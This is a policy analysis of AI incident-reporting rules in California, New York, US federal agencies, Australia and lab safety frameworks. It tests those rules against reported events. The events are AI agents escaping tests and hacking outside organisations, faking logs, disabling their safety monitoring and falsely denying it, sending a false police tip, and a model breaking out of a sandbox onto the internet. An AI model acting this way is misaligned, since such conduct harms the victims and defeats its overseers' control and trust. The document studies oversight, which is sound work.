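| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |

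According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. It could still argue that the engineers who knew the facts had no reason to see their importance.

New York conceded a lot in the amendments. The original maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the state kept some powers that California lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes fees on developers, disclosure statements, and a power to consider additional reporting requirements. The last might let New York require reports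 on more than its statutory definition covers.

DIGIT, the New York state office that will handle the reports, opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Nothing requires New York and California to compare the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

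### Whether federal law could displace them

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself repeal any state law. Congress could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute.

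SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. This could matter for labs that supply the military or intelligence agencies if their contracts forbid them to disclose an incident.

Both states can also accept federal standards in place of their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer could then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that chose it, though their reports might no longer go to California. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes a similar power in New York.

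### The five events under each law

The espionage campaign run with Claude took place before either law was in force, and neither would have required a report. People directed the intrusions, so Claude was not acting without meaningful human oversight. No known loss came near $1 billion. Claude misled the attackers about its results, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer.

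The Hugging Face intrusion involved two kinds of conduct covered by the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But it did not cause enough damage to meet the definition, and the loss of control is not reportable either because nobody was hurt. Only the faked logs give a plausible ground for a report. If OpenAI had discovered a qualifying deception by 5 July, when it opened its internal incident, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. New York's would have been 8 July, three days before the intrusion began.

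The Medicare portal breach caused no death, injury or large loss, and nothing published about it suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Its location in Australia would not exclude it, because SB 53 applies to incidents involving a developer's models and does not say where the harm must occur. Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it to California's emergency office but not to the Australian government.

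The false tip to the Philadelphia police also lacks the required harm, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model. The same is true of the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed alongside it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 applications, all incomplete and none processed. If the police had acted on the tip and injured someone, that single injury could have been enough, provided that the model counted as a frontier model and the episode counted as a loss of control.

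Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos could discover serious software flaws is not a critical safety incident in either state. KQED also describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system. The model did so and then, without being asked, found a way to the wider internet. This would probably not qualify either, because exceeding the task is not necessarily deception.

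California could still have learned about Mythos in other ways. If Anthropic had assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it had to send the state a summary on its regular schedule. The launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April probably also counted as deployment, because SB 53's definition includes making a model available to outside partners unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If it did, Anthropic had to publish its transparency report by that date, months before most of the flaws in its public ledger became known.

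## The 2026 US federal and Australian responses: reporting uninstructed actions by AI agents

California and New York mostly require a lab to report only after an injury or a very large loss. Three US federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, proposed a different test in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026. Their test is based on whether an AI agent did something significant that nobody had told it to do.

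The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) links the practices to a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

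### What makes an event a control incident

In a control incident, an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by its operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, as long as they serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The actions can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and they need not affect anyone outside the company. For example, an agent that takes over its own lab's server can cause a control incident before any outsider notices.

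An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a company's agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to email the company's files to a stranger (prompt injection), and does so, the agencies treat the email as instructed because the attacker asked for it. They also treat actions as instructed if they result from a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in the model. Instructed actions do not count as the "primary cause" of a control incident. That wording allows for a mixed case, in which an agent follows an attacker's first instruction and then goes much further by itself.

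A control incident originates in an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident affects a computer system or its data. OpenAI's agents caused both when they broke into Hugging Face. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes only a control incident, and a thief who copies a hospital's records causes only a cybersecurity incident. The distinction affects who is best placed to report. CIRCIA requires the owner of the affected system, who can see the damage, to report, but usually only the agent's operator can tell whether anybody instructed the agent.

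A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An example might be an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but is stopped by a monitor before using it. The relevant risk is loss of control, not harm. If an agent enters an outside company's server and damages nothing, the event is already an incident under the federal definition, while a law based on harm would treat it as a near miss at most.

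Measuring agents against their operators' own limits could lead careful labs to report more incidents than labs with few rules, because detailed rules give agents more to break. The word "implicit" should reduce this problem, since few operators could argue that they had silently allowed their agents to break into other people's computers.

### Telling victims, the government and the public

Under the last three of the ten practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for information about near misses as well as incidents. The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They ask for tamper-resistant logs, which is sensible because METR found that OpenAI's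 agents had faked parts of their logs.

Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help a victim who knows which lab to call. Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it, would have had to contact several labs or go through a government agency that hears from all of them.

The practices are voluntary, so a lab that ignores them misses no legal deadline. Labs may also wonder who will read their reports. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) says that staff at the NIST centre that helped write the practices are reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

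### The White House demand of 9 October

A week before the agencies published their practices, the White House made a blunter demand through its Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. President Trump created the task force to carry out an accord he had signed with AI companies in September. Daws (2026) counts six frontier developers in the arrangement in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The accord is not legally binding, and Stan (2026) writes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force "has no statutory authority".

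The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and the false police tip. Hoefer explains that in the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

The Force's leaders responded the next day with a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with law enforcement and repair any damage. They told Anthropic that they expected full transparency to the affected organisations and the public, and that "this notification and remediation process is not optional".

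The statement does not define an incident or set a minimum severity. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as covering any instance of rogue behaviour. The visa case suggests that the threshold is low. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that nobody had compromised the department's systems, but the Force called the episode fraudulent use of government systems.

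The statement does not specify a penalty either. The Force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance the Justice Department issued on 3 December "creates no new legal obligations". The department also indicated that unplanned AI behaviour is not a crime by itself and that prosecutors may count self-reporting in a company's favour. In November the Force had urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. A lab would not break a law by ignoring the statement, though its silence might anger the White House or break some other law.

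### The reporting process is still being built

On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, took charge of building a reporting system for the labs. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Attendees at the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

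The system does not appear to be running yet. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that in mid-November Michael was still working with the companies on standard protocols. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at about the same time the Force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Those reports would come from victims, so they could not replace reports from the labs.

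On 3 December the Force's leaders and company executives set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Until Michael's system opens, a lab that wants to comply can use the agencies' voluntary channels or contact the Force and the affected department directly, as Anthropic did.

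### What NIST's workshop left open

NIST had been working on how to manage AI incidents before the summer's escapes became public. On 14 May, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended its workshop on the subject.

NIST published the resulting report, IR 8621, in the autumn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises it as covering attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This scope is much wider than control incidents, and includes cases where someone deliberately uses a working model to do damage.

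The report lists work still to be done: better monitoring and evidence collection, ways to share incident information, and an update to NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. It also calls for clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. The October practices help developers but leave most questions open for deployers, to whom they "may also apply". If a bank's customer-service agent, built on a lab's model, starts opening accounts at other banks, the bank is the operator and knows what it told the agent to do. The lab knows more about why the model might not have followed its instructions, and neither company can be sure that the other will report the incident.

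### Australia accepts a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting

Australia's government has promised penalties but has not yet introduced the law that would impose them. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review that the government commissioned after learning of the Medicare breach. Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reporting would cover, among other things, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

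The government said it accepted the recommendations and had begun to implement them, but accepting this recommendation commits it only to considering the idea. Albanese went further in other announcements, saying that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties and that legislation planned for 2027 would include mandatory protections. The government is considering six obligations on AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents. The recommendation does not set a deadline for notification.

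Misaligned behaviour is a broad trigger for reporting. It could cover an agent that deceives its operator or sends false information to the police without breaking into anything, and it does not depend on the amount of damage. The government's complaint about OpenAI did not depend on that either. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor for personal privacy, but the government's media release called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

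Under recommendation 4, the government would explore ways to encourage timely reports of near misses, such as protections for labs that disclose them. The protections would be modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that organisations share about a cyber incident. Labs may need such protections because recommendation 8 raises the possibility of a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and a prompt, candid report could become evidence in a prosecution.

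The government has not published the review's findings, so the public can't tell how much of the delay the reviewers blamed on the government's own handling of the warning. Services Australia, which had been slow to act on OpenAI's email, helped conduct the review. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

### How to read "significant" and "immediately"

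The US agencies do not define "significant". They say that severity can depend on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a common severity score to future work. Until then, they say, each developer should set its own criteria, so one lab might treat an agent's escape onto the internet as serious while another logs it as a routine fault.

In a press release on 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". That sounds narrower than the joint definition, which includes incidents that stay entirely inside a lab. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the press release.

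Some filter is necessary, though. Johnson reports that many researchers at the labs think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. If companies reported every one immediately, officials would struggle to find the few that needed a quick response.

A filter based on the agent's actions would be easier to apply early than one based on the effects of those actions, because the lab's own logs record what the agent did. The effects may depend on luck, such as whether a spam filter catches a false tip. Less serious departures from instructions could go into a periodic summary.

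"Immediately" is no clearer, because the Force did not say when the reporting period starts. Hoefer identifies at least three relevant dates in the case of the false police tip. The model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The delay is months if measured from the event, and a week or two if measured from detection. OpenAI took longer to report the Medicare breach, at four weeks.

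It is hard to say when a lab has detected an incident. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that labs rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The first sign of an incident is therefore often an automated alert that no person has checked. Starting the reporting clock at every alert would produce many false alarms, but waiting until senior managers understand the event would excuse delays like OpenAI's in July. A workable compromise would be to start it when any employee has reasonable grounds to think that an agent has crossed a significant limit. The first notice could be brief, with details to follow.

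Immediate public disclosure can also conflict with the customary embargo on details of unpatched flaws. The Force's demand for "immediate and full transparency" has no exception for this, though a lab could announce a break-in quickly and withhold the technical details until the victim had fixed the flaw.

### The five events as control incidents

The espionage campaign run with Claude led to several successful intrusions, but it probably falls outside the definition because the spies chose the targets and directed the model. If the spies count as Claude's operator, the operator instructed the attacks. If Anthropic was the operator, the spies were an adversarial source, and the attacks still count as instructed. Part of the campaign might qualify only if Claude had done something significant that the spies had not asked for, such as attacking an organisation they had not chosen.

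The exclusion makes sense for guidance about agents that escape control, because the remedies differ. A lab can ban a spy's account, but an agent that ignores its limits needs better containment or different training. But the definition would miss most deliberate misuse of AI in cyberattacks if it were used as a general reporting threshold. The Force's demand would cover the campaign, because it applies to any incident involving a company's model.

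The Hugging Face intrusion is a clear control incident. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within a test, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company did not instruct them to target Hugging Face. The definition would also have applied long before the intrusion, when the agents reached the internet in May and when they took over OpenAI's package server in June.

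In Australia, the agent got past Services Australia's controls, whereas the definition refers to limits imposed by the agent's operator. But OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending, and that request surely implied a limit against breaking into government systems. The NSA's release gives exploiting a flaw to gain unauthorised access as an example of what control incidents can lead to. The agent's failed attempt to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would be at least a near miss.

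Whether the false police tip is reportable depends almost entirely on the word "significant". The agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders among the possible forms of a control incident, so the tip could qualify even though the model didn't break into anything. A lab that judged severity by effects could still leave the tip out, because it went to spam. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, since the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process.

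Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos could discover serious software flaws is neither a control incident nor a near miss, because the model was doing what its testers had asked. In another test, an early version broke out of an isolated system and then, without being asked, went onto the wider internet. That second step could be a control incident even though it harmed nobody.

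## What labs promise to disclose, and what they have disclosed

Labs had written policies on dangerous models well before the White House demanded to be told about every incident. Each leading lab publishes a safety framework, which lists the capabilities the lab considers dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model has them. Most of the text is about the precautions, and only a few scattered clauses cover whom the lab will notify.

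The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for frontier labs. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic has two frameworks, though, and the better-known one sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic: no cyber threshold in the voluntary policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four dangers: help in making known chemical or biological weapons, help in developing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. The ability to break into any bank's computer systems would not by itself cross any of these thresholds.

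Anthropic's current policy does not promise to notify a government about a dangerous model or an incident. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared the labs' policies and quoted an earlier version's promise that "we will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections above the second of Anthropic's safety levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The closest provision in the current version is a plan to share research with policymakers on how people might use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

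Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. A Risk Report could include an incident as evidence of how a model behaves, but perhaps months after a victim needed to know about it.

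Anthropic addresses cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The framework also covers how the company responds to safety incidents. It covers cyberattacks more fully than Anthropic's separate voluntary policy, although the company described that policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

### OpenAI: legal duties, and one voluntary notice

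OpenAI uses its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sorts cyber capability into three tiers. A tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists attacks that use known methods. A tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. A tier 3 model can automatically find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

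The tiers help OpenAI decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. For incidents, it relies on a separate response plan. OpenAI describes that plan's definition of an incident as broad but does not give it in the framework. After an incident, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and promises to file any required report by the legal deadline. It also considers whether other "external outreach is advisable", so it can decide whether to tell a victim if no law requires it.

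A second OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers severe risks whether or not a law does. It led to an unusually quick disclosure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The definition of Critical is nearly identical to that of tier 3. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

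OpenAI said it published for the sake of transparency and cited no clause that obliged it to. It still applied a written definition, and it published because it could not rule out the capability, without waiting for proof. It was much slower to disclose intrusions that summer. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, five days after the Astra notice, but took another four weeks to tell the Australians. A company will usually find it easier to announce that a model may be dangerously capable, which may even help to sell it, than to admit that one has broken into a government's computers.

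### Google DeepMind: an aim to tell governments

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Cyberattacks are one of the areas with such a level. This version added lower levels for less severe risks, but not for cyber. The company also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may soon reach a critical level. When a model passes an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, which need not include telling anyone outside the company.

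The Future of Life Institute quotes the previous version, under which the company would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model at a critical level posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and if sharing would make frontier AI safer. A copy on ConductAtlas, stored in July 2026, includes the same aim.

The word "unmitigated" gives the company wide discretion. If Google DeepMind judges that its own safeguards have dealt with the risk, it has nothing left to share, and no outsider checks that judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique on Substack, welcomes the new lower levels but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

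| Policy | Cyber event or level that leads to notice | Who would hear | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | None | The public, through Risk Reports on other dangers | Commitment to publish the reports |
| OpenAI's governance framework | An incident that a law makes reportable | The authority that the law names | Commitment |
| OpenAI's governance framework | An incident for which outreach seems advisable | Whomever OpenAI chooses | Discretion |
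| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical level with an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Government authorities | Intention |

### Misuse reports cover attempts, but mostly ones the lab has stopped

Labs have disclosed more than they promised to. They publish threat-intelligence reports on deliberate misuse, which describe who tried to abuse a model, how they did it and what the company did in response. The Future of Life Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, two from Anthropic in 2025, and one from Google in January 2025. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign run with Claude is a report of this kind.

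The threshold for these reports seems to require little or no harm but high certainty about who misused the model. Google's report covered attempts by scammers and state-aligned groups to misuse its Gemini models, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI's reports name groups and give the number of accounts it banned and operations it ended. A lab can write such a report only after it has identified a misuser and, in most cases, shut the account. Operations that a lab noticed but could not attribute are much less likely to appear, and readers cannot tell how many there were.

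The timing of disclosures seems to follow a publishing schedule more than the events. In 2025, OpenAI's reports came out in February, June and October. That is fast enough for researchers who study attackers' methods but far too slow for a company whose network an attacker is still using. Anthropic also publishes counts of banned accounts and law enforcement requests, which give a sense of volume but almost none of severity.

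### Flaws in other people's software

When a model finds a vulnerability in someone else's product, the lab follows the custom of coordinated disclosure. The threshold for reporting is a real flaw, and the lab first tells whoever can fix it. OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to JFrog within a day, sooner than it told anyone about any of the intrusions except the one at Hugging Face.

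In its open-source work, Anthropic has in practice used human review as the threshold for disclosure, and most of its candidate flaws were still awaiting review in October. Its public ledger counts findings still under embargo, so it shows roughly how many flaws the company is holding back, which the CVE list does not.

### Published accounts of agents misbehaving

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

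OpenAI did not require harm to anyone outside the company to count those last two cases. Its October threshold was therefore close to the federal definition of a control incident, which depends on whether an agent broke its operator's limits. Its threshold for publishing promptly was much higher. Most of the 19 cases were at least three months old by mid-October, because OpenAI found many of them by searching old logs.

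Anthropic's threshold seems to have dropped in the same period. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) summarises a 31 July disclosure that three Claude models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure. By 9 October, Anthropic was reporting that a model had submitted a form to the police. The later report covered unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, so it would have excluded the same action by a model working for a customer.

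OpenAI's selection of 19 cases is still hard to judge. Many lab researchers suspect that hundreds or thousands of escapes happened over the summer. If so, the 19 passed some filter, and readers cannot tell from the number alone what that filter was. The Astra notice is easier to assess because OpenAI published the definition it applied.

### Telling other labs through the Frontier Model Forum

A lab that wants to warn its competitors can use an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

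- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats to those models, such as people trying to steal or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as offensive cyber skill or acting autonomously

A capability finding fits the last category even if there is no victim, so one lab could warn the others that its new model can break into browsers before telling the public anything. An agent's intrusion into an outside company fits less well, because the threats category covers attacks on frontier models, not attacks by them. The lab could share what the intrusion showed about the model's autonomy, but the agreement has no obvious place for the intrusion itself or for the company it hit.

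The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving evaluations or fixing weaknesses in their own systems. This restriction matters because a warning about one lab's new capability also gives its competitors commercially useful information. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gives no example or count of what they shared. The Future of Life Institute had earlier found the details of use unclear. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

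The Forum wants near misses to go through such voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report would bury the useful reports, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty. It also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. These worries are reasonable, but the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting. The Forum published its arguments on 12 May, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the summer's escapes. Its agreement had been running for over a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not in the pilot and received no warning.

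### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

Hugging Face has since led the drafting of an alternative with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and their customers, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and operational near misses. The alliance would analyse each submission, notify the affected parties and point out recurring control failures among its members, as SiliconANGLE reports.

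SAFE would set its threshold well below that of any of the laws, and it would warn the victim, which the Forum's agreement does not provide for. The alliance had more than 120 members in August, including banks, chipmakers and security firms. Its weakness is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which hold the logs of most of the known events, had not joined. Microsoft and Amazon, which take part in the Forum's pilot, have given code to the alliance and could in theory share lessons between the two, though the Forum restricts how they may use what they learn there.

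The proposal went out for public comment through the Linux Foundation, and the exchange does not appear to have handled a report yet.

### What evaluators inside the labs may publish

An outsider with access to a lab's logs could reveal an event that the lab would rather keep quiet. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the research nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

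OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Delaying a paper on how to test models may do little harm, but delaying an incident report could hold back a warning during the weeks when it would help.

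Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to require embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's own step as voluntary and notes that the White House accord of September advocated similar steps. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The accord is also voluntary, so a lab could end its arrangement after an embarrassing report.

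Anthropic's scaling policy separately provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic could withhold from reviewers only what the law or its legal rights required, and it would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable. But it must commission a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions.

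A right to publish does not oblige an evaluator to notify victims. An evaluator who finds signs of a break-in can write about it eventually, but the victim needs to be told directly and promptly.

### What the policies would have required for the five events

Apart from promises to obey the law, the three frameworks would not have required a lab to report any of the five events.

Anthropic chose to disclose the espionage campaign run with Claude. Its policy at the time still had the clause on notifying the US government, but that clause depended on how much protection a model needed, not on how anyone used it. The current policy would not require notice either.

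Under OpenAI's framework, staff would have checked whether the law required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the EU's Code of Practice gives the strongest ground for one. The framework's incident procedure did not oblige OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, but OpenAI did so within a day of making the connection. The Medicare breach was unlikely to be reportable under the laws that bind OpenAI, so OpenAI had to decide whether contacting Australia was "advisable". It evidently decided that it was, but the framework sets no deadline for such outreach.

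Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is publicly available, so Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover it. Anthropic might include the tip in one as evidence of how the model behaves, if it considered the tip relevant to the catastrophic risks the reports address. The policy did not require Anthropic to tell the police.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no cyber threshold that Claude Mythos could have crossed. If Google DeepMind had made the same finding about a model at the company's critical cyber level, it would have aimed to inform a government unless it judged its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic could have told the other labs through the Forum, whose agreement permits such a warning but does not require it.

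## Should a capability discovery with no victim be reportable?

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 hurt nobody, so none of the incident definitions covered their results. Yet the company thought the results were serious enough that it did not make the model generally available. If a lab learns that its model can break into widely used software, the people who run that software have an obvious interest in knowing before somebody tries. It is harder to say when a lab has learned this, and how a regulator could distinguish a real finding from marketing.

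### What Anthropic found

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A small team then spent several weeks looking for flaws in real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's method. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and experiment. Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

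Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write code to exploit them. One flaw, in an operating system known mainly for its security, was 27 years old.

The exploits were the bigger change. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and a smaller model took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company was most worried by the model's ability to combine such pieces into a whole attack.

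Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute these capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A lab can therefore develop a model with a dangerous capability without trying to, and will find out only if it runs the right tests.

### Whom Anthropic told, and what the law required

Anthropic announced the finding on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations had access to the model. They could use it only for defensive security work. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company added about 150 organisations in June.

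Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government before the limited release of Mythos, according to the Miami Herald. NCT, a news site relaying an Axios story of 29 March, describes private warnings that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. It also reports that an accidental data leak had exposed the model's existence three days earlier.

Anthropic's briefing did not give CISA the means to check what it had heard. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had received the briefing but had no access to the model, Mythos. The NSA was using it, and the Commerce Department's AI centre was reportedly testing it. In June, Defense One (2026) described CISA's access as imminent. By then, federal technology officials were complaining privately that the White House's cyber office had not told them enough about how to use Mythos to look for flaws.

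None of the laws covered so far required Anthropic to give those briefings or restrict the model. Its own scaling policy did not require the restriction either, according to a footnote in the system card. SB 53 probably required a public transparency report by the launch, and the system card may have served as that report, since it covers tests under the framework that Anthropic wrote for that law.

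### How well the claims held up

Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's evidence in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the document existed in April.

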